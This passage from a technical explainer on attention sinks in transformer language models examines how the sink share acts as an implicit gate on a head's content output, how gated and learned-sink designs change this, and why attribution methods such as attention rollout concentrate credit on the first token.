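| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.05 | 74.67 | 79.05 |

Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing all heads negligible, which fairly describes the one-point drop in Qwen3-14B's average but not the results for Qwen3-8B. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, Qwen3-8B lost half of its margin over guessing. Its score on school mathematics problems barely moved, from 87.64 to 87.57, so testing only mathematics would have missed the loss.

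The last column supports the narrower claim that, in heads that attend mostly to the first token, these models can do without its value on these benchmarks. The damage seems to come from heads with weaker sinks, where that value may have some other use.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B while the model read 128 passages of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. They argue that shrinking the vector should have made little difference if the sink were a passive store for spare attention.

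The results of the two experiments conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Shrinking the value in every head of a layer corresponds to the middle column of the table above, and both experiments found harm in that case. Nobody has reported perplexity in Llama with only the high-sink heads zeroed, which would be the closest test of the disagreement.

Other differences could also affect the size of the damage. Perplexity averages over the probability of every token, so it can reflect a small, widespread change that leaves the answers to benchmark questions the same. The timing may also differ. Every position lost the sink's input in the Llama experiment, but Fu and colleagues describe zeroing the sink's value after the model had filled its cache. If that means after the model had read the prompt, only the tokens after the prompt lost that input.

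A rise in perplexity after removing the sink's value doesn't show what that value is for. Suppose a head adds almost the same small vector at every position. Later layers were trained with that vector present, so removing it can harm predictions even if it carries no information about the text. Showing that the vector's direction matters would require replacing it with one of the same length that points elsewhere.

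### Does the sink work against content?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone believe the direction of the sink's value vector causes the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the value vectors of the first token and a content token is about −0.2, compared with about 0.2 between two content tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues independently found median cosines between −0.1 and −0.2 for the sink in all five of their models.

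These angles suggest that the sink may offset some of what a head picks up from irrelevant tokens. A head gives a small amount of attention to hundreds of tokens that have nothing to do with its query. Because their value vectors share a direction, they don't mostly cancel as vectors at random angles would, but add up to a sizable vector that carries little information. A sink whose value vector points the other way subtracts part of it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found support for this idea in heads that write short outputs. Those outputs lay outside the range of directions typical of content values, but fell inside it when the sink's value was set to zero.

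Opposite directions also change how the length of the output depends on the sink share. Let a be the sink share, S the length of the sink's projected value, K the length of the content tokens' average value (weighted by attention), and c the cosine between the two. Then

output length = √( a²S² + 2a(1 − a)cSK + (1 − a)²K² )

The formula is the usual rule for the length of a sum of two vectors, one of length aS and the other of length (1 − a)K. Its only assumption is that K and c stay roughly constant as the sink share changes, and in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B this holds fairly well. With K = 1, S = 0.3 and c = −0.2, it gives:

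| Sink share | Length of content part | Length of sink part | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The output is shortest, at about 0.27, when the sink share is near 0.88. It then grows to 0.3 when the sink has all the attention, even though the content part keeps shrinking. Once the sink share passes 0.77, the sink's part is longer than the content part, so the sink's value makes up most of the head's output.

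The curve is weaker evidence of opposition than Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest. They attribute the minimum below a share of 1 to the negative cosine, but a cosine of zero also produces a minimum, with a length of 0.29 at a share of 0.92. The output would keep shrinking up to a share of 1 only if the cosine were at least S/K, which is 0.3 here. In this example, most of the effect comes from the sink's value being nonzero, and its opposite direction adds a little.

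The sink value's opposition to the content values matters more when a head spreads its remaining attention over many tokens. If the content values each have length 1 and cosines of 0.2 with each other, an even average over many of them is only about 0.45 long, because they partly cancel. The sink's value is now two thirds as long as that average, and the cosine between them is about −0.45. As the sink's share of attention rises from 0 to 0.63, the output shrinks from 0.45 to 0.19, then grows to 0.30 at a share of 1. The proposed function of cancelling an accumulation of weak attention would be most useful in such a head.

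At the lower end of the range that Mudarisov and colleagues measured, where S is 0.05, the sink's value is close to zero in absolute terms. With K = 1 and c = −0.2, the output falls to about 0.05 and stays there. But when the sink's share reaches 0.95, it adds a vector as long as the content's. Whether a sink's value is negligible therefore depends on what else the head is writing.

If opposition mattered for predictions, zeroing the value in heads with high sink shares should reduce performance, but Fu and colleagues found no reduction on their benchmarks. This is the best evidence that the sink doesn't have an active role in those heads, although it comes from two Qwen models and from measures that can miss small changes.

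### Sinks that carry information

A vector that a head adds equally at every position acts as a constant bias. But if only some tokens attend to the sink, the head adds the same vector to each of those tokens, and they carry it into later layers, which can use it as a tag. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) call this "catch, tag, release" in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*.

They prove that a two-layer transformer can use this mechanism to average the numbers after a separator. For example, in the sequence 3, 5, separator, 4, 8, the 4 and the 8 attend almost entirely to the separator in the first layer and receive its tag. The 3 and the 5 come before the separator, so the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to the tagged numbers and to nothing else, which gives (4 + 8)/2 = 6. The separator is a sink with no number of its own,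 but its value vector has to be large in the direction that represents the tag, so zeroing that vector would leave the second layer unable to distinguish the numbers after the separator from those before it.

The evidence from a real language model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found two sinks in one layer 3 head of Phi-3 Medium, and the head's outputs fell into groups according to which sink each token had attended to. The same groups were still visible in layer 17, which shows that the tag persists but not that later layers use it.

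Zhang and colleagues also compressed the model by half with three methods. One method preserved the sinks, and the model it produced improved more from worked examples in the prompt than the models produced by the other two methods, which lost some sinks. One of those two models didn't improve at all. Tags might help the model keep the examples apart, but the compression methods differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues propose their mechanism for sinks that appear later in a text, and suggest that the earlier accounts of sinks as biases or off switches are right about the first token.

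Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in one image model, the vision transformer DINOv2-Giant. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every part of the image. Zeroing the short value vectors had little effect on the final layer, but replacing them with ordinary ones disrupted it. Removing the deeper sinks' contribution also changed the final layer. Replacing a deeper sink's value vector with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's, so what these sinks supply is partly interchangeable.

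Models that read both images and text show the same contrast. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in models whose layers can all attend to the whole input, sinks among the image tokens take 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but account for only 3% to 16% of the output's length. Removing their contribution barely changes the output's direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between the outputs before and after. In Gemma-4, the sliding-window layers can't attend to the sink at the start of the text, and the image sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary length. Removing these sinks' contribution changes the output's direction much more, with cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.67.

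## When a head's sink share rises, has the head switched off?

A rising sink share reduces what a head writes about content, but the head has switched off only if it writes almost nothing about content. The sink share alone is often not enough to determine this. A small rise can change which token gets the most attention while hardly affecting the output, and longer value vectors can offset a large rise. Conversely, in some newer models a head can attend almost entirely to content and still write very little.

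### The gate and the content average

Because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, it splits into a part from content and a part from the sink. Let a be the sink share, and let w₁, w₂, … be the weights of the content tokens, which add up to 1 − a. Dividing each of them by 1 − a gives renormalized weights u₁, u₂, … that add up to one. The output is then

head output = (1 − a) × (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) + a × (sink's value vector)

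The sum in the first brackets is the content average, and the factor in front of it, 1 − a, is the implicit gate. Their product is the content write, the part of the output that comes from content tokens. Fu and colleagues derive the same formula without the last term, because they take the sink's value to be zero. Their zeroing experiment supports this assumption for heads with a high sink share but not for all heads, so the last term can matter. They compare the heads in a layer to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, with the gate in the role of the router, which sets how much each expert contributes.

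The renormalized weights don't depend on the sink. Each one is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of the content logits, which is the weight softmax would give without the sink. In the "The cat sat" example, the content average is (0.33, 1.33) and the gate is 0.17, so the content write is about (0.06, 0.22). BOS adds (0.08, 0), so the head outputs (0.14, 0.22).

### What stays the same

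Whether a rising sink share only scales down the computation through the value vectors, as the formula might suggest, depends on what "the computation" means.

Generating text never changes the trained matrices that produce the value vectors and map them into the residual stream. In an ordinary model with a full cache, the value vectors of earlier tokens don't change either. Both facts hold for every head at every step, whether or not the head is active, so neither is evidence that a particular head is still active.

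The content average stays the same if only the sink's logit changes, or if all the content logits shift by the same amount. But the sink's key doesn't change during generation, so a higher sink share usually comes from a new query, which can change each logit by a different amount. The table compares two ways the sink share could rise in the example.

| Change | Sink share | Renormalized weight of "cat" | Content write |
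|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.67 | (0.057, 0.225) |
| BOS logit rises from 4 to 6 | 0.97 | 0.67 | (0.009, 0.036) |
| Query becomes twice as long | 0.98 | 0.87 | (0.003, 0.036) |

In the second row, the content write keeps its direction but becomes about six times shorter. In the third, doubling the query's length doubles all the logits, which raises the sink share slightly more and also shifts the content average toward "cat". The two sink shares are almost identical, so we can't tell from them whether the mixture of content has changed. We can tell by comparing the renormalized weights before and after. New tokens can also change the mixture, because each one that isn't a sink joins the content average.

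Even if a head selects the same mixture from the text, its effect on the model can shrink, because it passes a shorter vector to later layers. At some point the vector is too short to influence the prediction.

### Four changes in attention

The cases below use invented numbers. The third column gives the attention on one source token in the first case and on all content tokens in the others. The fourth column gives the length of the value vector or content average that this attention multiplies.

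| Case | Sink share | Attention followed | Value length | Length written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The top token changes | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 1 → 1 | 0.46 → 0.43 |
| 2. The values get longer | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 1 → 2 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| 3. Attention moves between sinks | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 1 → 1 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| 4. The sink takes nearly everything | 0.60 → 0.95 | 0.40 → 0.05 | 1 → 1 | 0.40 → 0.05 |

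In Case 1, the most-attended token changes from the source to the sink, but the source's write falls by only 7% and the gap between the two logits changes by only 0.13. A researcher who records only the top token at each step would report that the head had moved to the sink. When the two logits are this close, the top token could alternate between source and sink for hundreds of tokens while the head does almost the same thing throughout.

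**Case 2.** The head gives half as much attention to content, but the content average is twice as long, so the write keeps its size. The value vectors in the cache can't grow, so the head must be attending to different tokens or weighting the same ones differently. It could have moved to tokens with longer value vectors, or from many tokens, whose value vectors partly cancel, to just one. In the earlier example with cosines of 0.2, moving to one token would raise the length of the content average from about 0.45 to 1.

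Either way, the direction of the write will probably change along with the mixture. If the write stays the same size, the head is still writing, but it may not be passing on the same information.

**Case 3.** The first token's share falls from 0.60 to 0.10, and a newly generated full stop takes the 0.50 it lost. If both tokens have value vectors close to zero, the content write is the same as before. Someone who counts only the first token as a sink would wrongly calculate that the gate had opened from 0.40 to 0.90. Fu and colleagues therefore generalize the gate to one minus the combined share of all sinks, which stays at 0.40 here.

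This holds only if the full stop is nearly empty. Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation often gathers information from the words before it, and suggest looking for tokens that combine high attention with a short value vector. If the full stop's value vector had length 1, attending to it would add a vector 0.50 long, more than the 0.40 from content. The attention would then have moved from an empty token to an informative one.

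**In case 4**, the content write becomes eight times smaller while the value vectors keep their length. Measured by what it writes about content, the head really has switched off for this query. This requires the sink's logit to rise by about 2.5 relative to the log-sum-exp of the content logits, roughly twenty times the change in case 1.

The length of the total output can hide even this. If the sink's value has a length of 0.3 and points slightly against the content, as in the earlier table of output lengths, the total output shrinks only from 0.40 to 0.28, because the sink supplies most of what remains. If the sink's value has a length of 0.05, the output shrinks from 0.40 to 0.06. Measuring the content write separately avoids this problem.

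The effect of a rise in sink share also depends on where the share starts. If the content average stays the same, the content write changes in proportion to the gate, which is one minus the sink share. A rise from 0.10 to 0.50 therefore leaves more than half of the write in place, while a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 leaves only a fifth of it, even though the second rise looks tiny on a plot.

A head can output almost nothing for one query and still be active for the next. Fesser and colleagues trained single attention heads to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and to reproduce all other tokens. The heads learned to direct attention from the flagged tokens to a sink with a value vector near zero, while still reproducing the others. Seeing Case 4 at a single step is therefore not evidence of a lasting change in the head.

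### How often heads close

In ordinary prose, most heads seem to split their attention between sinks and other tokens most of the time. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from four novels. Sinks received 60% of all attention, but half of the heads gave them 90% or more of their attention on at most 3.8% of queries. A quarter of the heads did so on at least 22.6%.

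If heads were always either fully open or fully closed, an average sink share of 60% would mean they were closed about 60% of the time. Most heads are closed far less often than that, so intermediate shares must be common. Changes like those in the first two cases are therefore a practical concern, because a head's sink share can start at 0.60 and change a lot without the head closing.

Oskin's broad definition of a sink covers BOS, the first 64 positions, every newline and any token that takes more than 5% of the attention in the passage. Some of these tokens are probably ordinary content. At layer 2, for example, the residual stream of the first newline was 712 times as long as the median token's, but the residual streams of later newlines had ordinary lengths. A narrower definition would give lower sink shares and make closed heads rarer still. The measurements also come from short passages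 of existing novels, so they don't show how often heads close late in a long reply.

In two layers, Oskin took the attention that heads gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the most recent 64 tokens. This harmed predictions more than zeroing the heads did. The result supports the idea that a sink keeps irrelevant content out of the residual stream, since writing the wrong content can do more damage than writing nothing.

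Fu and colleagues score a head's importance by its average gate. In the LLaMA, Qwen and gpt-oss families, a small group of heads had high scores and many others had low ones, and the imbalance grew with model size. They call this head collapse. But the score uses only attention weights, so it would underrate a head like the one in case 2. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found output size to be a better indicator, and it wouldn't underrate such a head.

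Some evidence suggests that these low gates waste capacity. Fu and colleagues trained models with an added penalty for uneven gates, and the average benchmark score of an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model rose from 45.5 to 46.8. The average also rose in all eight other combinations of model size and attention design. But the penalty may have helped for other reasons, since it changes how the whole model trains.

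### Can the rest of the model compensate?

A reduction in the size of a head's output matters less if later parts of the model enlarge the output again or supply the same information another way. Normalization is the obvious candidate for enlarging it, because it rescales vectors, but its effect depends on where in the model it happens.

#### Normalization

Most large language models normalize the residual stream before each attention block and each feed-forward block. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. This rescales everything in the stream together, so if what one head adds shrinks and the rest of the stream doesn't, that head's share of the normalized vector still falls.

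Suppose the rest of the stream has a length of 10 and lies at right angles to the head's write, which falls from 4 to 0.5. After dividing by the total length, the head's part falls from 0.37 to 0.05. This is a 7.4-fold drop, compared with eightfold before normalization, so normalization offsets very little of it. If the rest of the stream had a length of only 1, the head's part would fall much less, from 0.97 to 0.45. The rest of the stream is unlikely to be that small in a large model, where any one head supplies a small part of the total. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, has 36 layers with 64 heads each, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

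Normalizing each head's output separately would have a much stronger effect. If the sink's value is zero, the gate multiplies the whole output by one number, and the normalization then divides that number out, so the sink share could rise from 0.60 to 0.95 without making the write any smaller. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this normalization in one variant in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, and it lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.85.

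If the sink's value isn't zero, closing the gate in such a model turns the output toward the sink's value instead of shrinking it. With a sink value of length 0.3, the sink's part at a share of 0.95 would be nearly six times as long as the content part, and normalization would enlarge both. The content would still lose most of its influence, but only because the sink's value would make up most of the output.

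A third option is to normalize the combined output of all the heads in a layer before adding it to the residual stream. This would restore the size of the combined output if all the heads' outputs shrank together. It would do little for a single head whose output shrank while the others' did not.

#### Other heads and layers

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't respond to each other's output, but later layers can. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), removing the output of one attention layer caused another layer to compensate.

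Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads. They measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the model's score for the correct next token. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and ran the later layers again. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the score drops by only 0.2, the later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3.

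Many heads in the later layers of the models tested showed this kind of repair. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalization alone. Removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up the other components' outputs.

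These results show that a model can tolerate a smaller write from one head, but not that it compensates when a head's own sink share rises. Rushing and Nanda removed outputs that the later layers would normally receive. When a head's sink share rises without intervention, the later layers may be receiving input of a kind that was very common in training, with nothing to compensate for. Another head may also have been supplying the same information already, in which case the write had little effect even before it shrank.

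### Models with a learned sink

In gpt-oss, the learned number that OpenAI adds to each head's softmax enters the denominator as if it were the logit z of an extra token:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) + exp(z))

The extra term has no value vector, so if no real token acts as a sink, the head's output is exactly the gate times the content average. The same derivation as for an ordinary sink gives a gate of sigmoid(L − z), where L is the log-sum-exp of the logits of all real tokens.

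Because z is the same for every query, the gate can close only when L falls. An ordinary head can close by producing a query that matches the sink's key, but a gpt-oss head has to produce a query that matches none of the real keys well. Context length also affects the gate. If z is 8 and the exponentials of the real logits average 1.65, the gate is 0.36 with 1,000 tokens and 0.85 with 10,000. The gate opens because there are more tokens, even if none of them is relevant. Half of the attention layers in gpt-oss attend only to a window of 128 tokens, so L can't grow this way in those layers.

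In such a model, the weights on real tokens add up to the gate, so a closed head has a faint attention map. But software that rescales each row's real-token weights to sum to one would hide this faintness. If a head gives 0.04 to "cat", 0.01 to all other tokens combined and 0.95 to the learned sink, the rescaled map shows 80% of the attention on "cat", so the head looks sharply focused even though its gate is only 0.05.

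### Models with a gate on the output

Gated attention puts the gate after the softmax. The model computes a number between 0 and 1 from the residual stream at the current position, using a sigmoid, and multiplies the head's output by it:

head output = g × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that g controls only how strongly each head contributes and leaves the softmax unchanged. The attention weights therefore still sum to one when g is almost zero.

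Qiu and colleagues compared several versions of this gate in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any one token. They trained the models on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate for each dimension of a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
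| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Applied to the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| The same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current query, and it can close almost completely. The models in the last row had gates that couldn't go below 0.5, and so couldn't switch a head off, and they kept almost the whole sink. This is good evidence that heads in ordinary models use the sink to reduce their output, and mostly stop using it when they have another way to reduce their output.

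A gate on the value vectors doesn't replace the sink, even though the gate's average score is low. The gate depends on the token that supplies the information, not the one that receives it, so it can only shrink a token's value vector by the same amount for every later query. It can't switch the head off for one query and on for the next.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, tested the idea differently, by capping extreme values in the residual stream, which tokens with strong sinks typically have. With a cap of 100, training an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model failed. With gated attention, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. They conclude that a model needs some way to rescale attention output and that a gate can provide it. But the cap also affects extreme values unrelated to sinks, so this experiment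 is less direct than the comparison of gates.

#### Busy attention in a closed head

In a gated model, a head can look active on an attention map even when its gate is nearly closed. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to content but its gate is 0.05. The content average is then multiplied by 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. An ungated head with a sink share of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.05, almost the same amount, but its map shows nearly all the attention on the sink. A researcher who looked only at the maps would call the first head active and the second one switched off.

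The averages from Qiu and colleagues' models show how large this error could be. With one gate per head, about 93% of the attention goes to tokens other than the first, compared with 53% in the ungated model. But the average gate is 0.172, so if gate and attention vary independently, the average multiplier is about 0.16 in the gated model, less than a third of the ungated model's 0.53. The gated heads don't necessarily write less in absolute terms, because the two models were trained separately and the gated one could have learned longer value vectors.

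A gate with a separate number for each dimension can suppress some parts of the content average and let others through, which changes the direction of the write as well as its length. Two steps with identical attention weights can then pass on different information from the same tokens.

A gate with one number per head can be converted into a sink share, which makes different designs easier to compare. Let D be the sum of the exponentials of the logits. A gate of g has the same effect as adding one token with a value of zero and an exponential of

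D × (1 − g) / g

to the softmax. In "The cat sat" without BOS, D is 11.1, and a gate of 0.17 corresponds to an extra exponential of about 54, roughly that of BOS in the original example. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes its gates in this way, as sink tokens that depend on the input. In its experiments with a 100-billion-parameter model, gates gave an average benchmark score of 64.4, compared with 62.5 for fixed sink tokens. The ability to set a different sink strength for each query may explain the advantage.

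High attention can also fall on positions that hold no information. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) studied models that read images and text and set aside positions for an additional signal. In seven gated designs, these positions received 33 to 40 times as much attention as an even share, and the figure was the same when they held only zeros. Turning the signal fully on reduced the attention, in some designs to about twice an even share. Attention to these positions therefore does not show whether the model uses the signal.

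#### Gates and sinks together

A model with an explicit gate can still have sinks. Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the large drop in sink share when they added a gate to models with about one million parameters, though the effect may require larger models or more training. When a gated model has sinks, the content average is multiplied by both the gate and one minus the sink share, and the two can be small for different reasons.

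The sinks that remain may also be of a different kind. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gates eliminated sinks whose value vectors were close to zero but increased the number of sinks that add a substantial shared vector to every position. If language models behave the same way, it would be a mistake to subtract the sink share in many gated heads, because attention to those sinks would contribute to the output. The length of a sink's value vector would show which kind it is.

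*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a learned sink in the softmax denominator, like the one in gpt-oss. Fu and colleagues report that its first token can still receive substantial attention. Suppose the learned sink takes 0.50 of the attention, the first token 0.30 and the content 0.20. Counting only the first token as the sink gives a gate of 0.70, and counting only the learned sink gives 0.50. If the first token's value is close to zero, the correct gate is 0.20.

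| Design | Sum of the weights on real tokens | What multiplies the content average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 1 | 1 − share of all sinks |
| Learned sink | Less than 1 | Sum of the weights on real tokens |
| Gate on the output | 1 | Gate × (1 − share of all sinks) |
| Learned sink and first-token sink | Less than 1 | 1 − share of both sinks |

The last row may not hold for DeepSeek-V4, because its first token is less likely to have an empty value. The model uses the same vector as both key and value for each cache entry, and it normalizes the compressed entries, which each combine several tokens, before attention. A normalized entry can't become an empty sink simply by having a very short value vector. The matrices after attention could still map it to almost nothing, so we would need to measure the projected value to know whether attention to the first token switches the head off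 or adds to its output.

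## Why do attributions traced through many layers or tokens end at the sink?

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so credit that an attribution method assigns to it usually stays there. When a method traces an output back through 32 layers, or through hundreds of generated tokens, more credit can reach the first token at each step. The sink can therefore collect most of the credit even if it adds very little to any one head's output. How fast the credit accumulates depends on whether the method uses value vectors and how it treats attention weights.

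### Attention rollout

Attention rollout uses only attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it as a way to combine the attention in separate layers into one map from outputs back to input tokens. In each layer, the method merges the heads into one attention matrix A, usually by averaging them. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, rollout gives that path equal weight:

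layer matrix = ½A + ½I

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves each position's credit where it is. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the final map.

The product describes a random walk from the output back to the input. In each layer, the walk stays at its current position with probability one half, and otherwise jumps to a token chosen according to the attention weights. The walk can't leave the first token, so that token is an absorbing state.

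Suppose the sink share is a at every position in every layer. The walk then avoids the sink in one layer with probability 1 − a/2. If a is 0.5, this probability is 0.75, and the fraction of the credit that has never reached the sink after 32 layers is 0.75³², or about 0.0001. The table shows the same calculation for other values of a.

| Sink share in every layer | Never reached the sink after 8 layers | After 16 layers | After 32 layers |
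|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Rollout also exaggerates changes. If the sink share rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the implicit gate in each layer falls by less than a third, from 0.7 to 0.5, but the credit left for content after 32 layers falls 55-fold. On a plot over generated tokens, the whole pathway from the prompt would seem to have switched off.

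*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result without a separate residual path. If every attention weight on a visible token is at least ε, the first token's share after L layers is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^L. In a long text the smallest weight is tiny, so this bound is weak. However, the proof only needs a minimum for the weight on the first token, which a strong sink makes large. If that minimum is 0.1, the first token's share is at least 96.5% after 32 layers.

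Attribution would collect at the first token even if no head had a sink. If every head spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens, each jump would land at a random position no later than the current one, and a walk starting at token 1,000 would reach the first token after 17 layers on average. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout for models without a causal mask and warned that a mask would bias it toward initial tokens. They suggested first normalizing the attention by the number of visible tokens. That might correct for the mask, but it wouldn't help with a head that actually gives half of its attention to the first token.

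Rollout maps of real models look much as these calculations predict. In the maps that *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows for six models, including Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B, most of the credit falls on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences are hard to tell apart. Something similar can happen without a causal mask. *ASAP* (2026), which studies image models, treats the sink as an attractor where the walk's probability accumulates.

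These attributions mistakenly treat attention as a transfer of information. If every head in a layer puts 0.95 of its attention on an empty sink, the position's vector barely changes, but rollout attributes 0.475 of the new vector to the first token.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how highly attribution methods rank the words of a correct answer within a passage, using Llama 3.1-8B and 350 questions with passages averaging 169 tokens. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, rollout scored 0.147 and random attributions scored 0.113. One sink at the top of an otherwise good ranking couldn't lower the score that much, so rollout must also have ranked the content tokens badly.

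### Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient times input measures how the model's score for an output would change if a token's embedding were scaled up slightly. A program computes the slope of the score with respect to each number in the embedding, multiplies the slope by that number and adds up the products. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this as a first-order Taylor expansion, or straight-line approximation.

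The gradient passes through both the value vectors and the attention weights. A sink whose value vector is near zero gets almost no credit through its value, but it can get some through its key, which affects how much attention is left for content. If a head would add E to the score with no attention on the sink, it adds (1 − a)E when the sink's share is a. The derivative of this amount with respect to the sink's logit is −a(1 − a)E, which is −0.25E at a share of 0.5 but only about −0.05E at 0.95.

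In the second case, removing the sink from the softmax would increase the head's output by 0.95E, about twenty times that slope. The gradient is therefore very small when the sink suppresses the most content. This may partly explain the tiny gradients that Clark and colleagues found for BERT's separators.

Normalization can also hide a sink. RMSNorm divides out a vector's length, so making the vector slightly longer has no effect on the normalized output. In the last layer, other positions use the first token's residual stream only after normalization. Gradient times input therefore gives that stream a score of almost exactly zero there, however much it contributes.

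Layer-wise relevance propagation usually avoids this problem by treating the normalization factor as a constant. The method starts with the output score, called relevance, and divides it among the components that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the version for transformers keeps the total relevance the same at every layer.

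If we also treat attention weights as constants, each token's share of a head's relevance depends on its value vector and its attention weight. In "The cat sat", if the score depends on the direction in which the head writes, BOS gets 0.17 of the head's relevance, which is its contribution weight. It would get 0.83 if only attention counted.

Using value vectors slows the accumulation at the first token, but that token is still an absorbing state. If only 3% of the relevance at other positions moves to the first token in each layer, and no relevance is negative, the first token has 62% of the relevance after 32 layers. Negative relevance can make the total rise or fall from layer to layer, so real curves may be less smooth.

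AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that Achtibat and colleagues designed for attention, passes relevance back through the softmax. Some relevance can therefore reach the keys and queries, so a sink whose value vector is zero can still receive credit for its effect on the attention weights.

### Circuit tracing with fixed attention

Circuit tracing builds a graph of the components inside a model that influenced an output and how they affected each other. Many methods hold attention weights constant to make this manageable. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, explains that such a graph shows where information flows through value vectors but not why the model attends where it does. It adds that earlier circuit tracing in language models has the same limitation.

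Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, measured how much attribution goes to BOS in a method of this kind. They randomly chose 128 neurons from the feed-forward block of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, they took the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly and traced the neuron's activation back to the input tokens. In later layers, most of the attribution went to BOS. They suggest a link to attention sinks and leave BOS out of the rest of their analysis.

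The method blocks gradients through queries and keys, so credit can travel from BOS to other positions only through value vectors. Short value vectors in individual heads can evidently add up to a large share of the credit over many layers. But the first token's vectors are the same in every text that starts with BOS, so they contain no information about the document. They are closer to a constant that the model adds in varying amounts. The texts are also short, so these results don't show how the share changes during a long reply.

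When attention is held fixed, a closing gate appears in the graph as weaker connections from content tokens, but the graph doesn't show why they weakened. Thresholds can also make a gradual change look sudden. Arora and colleagues keep only neurons that account for at least 0.5% of the output score. Suppose a neuron accounts for 2% and acts only through one head. If that head's gate closes from 0.40 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the neuron's share falls to 0.25% and it disappears from the graph.

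### Letting the attention weights change

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two complete runs of the model. One uses the original prompt, and the other replaces the prompt tokens under study with an end-of-sequence marker. Both runs use the same response, and the method divides the difference in its log-probability among the replaced tokens.

Both the attention weights and the value vectors in each head can differ between the runs. The method multiplies each change in value by the average attention weight, and each change in attention by the average value. For example, if a source's attention weight falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and its value falls from 1 to 0.2, the source's write falls by 0.38. The change in value accounts for 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 of this, and the change in attention accounts for 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the method held attention fixed at 0.4, it would calculate a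 fall of 0.32.

Tokens that are the same in both runs get a score of zero. If BOS is one of them, it scores zero no matter how much attention moves to it when the prompt is replaced, and the replaced tokens get the credit for that movement. This zero doesn't mean that the model could work without BOS, because both runs include it.

| Method | Uses value vectors | Accounts for changes in attention | Credit to an empty sink in one head |
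|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | No | No | Proportional to its attention |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Small changes only | Small if its share is near 0 or 1 |
| Relevance propagation or circuit tracing with fixed attention | Yes | No | Nearly zero |
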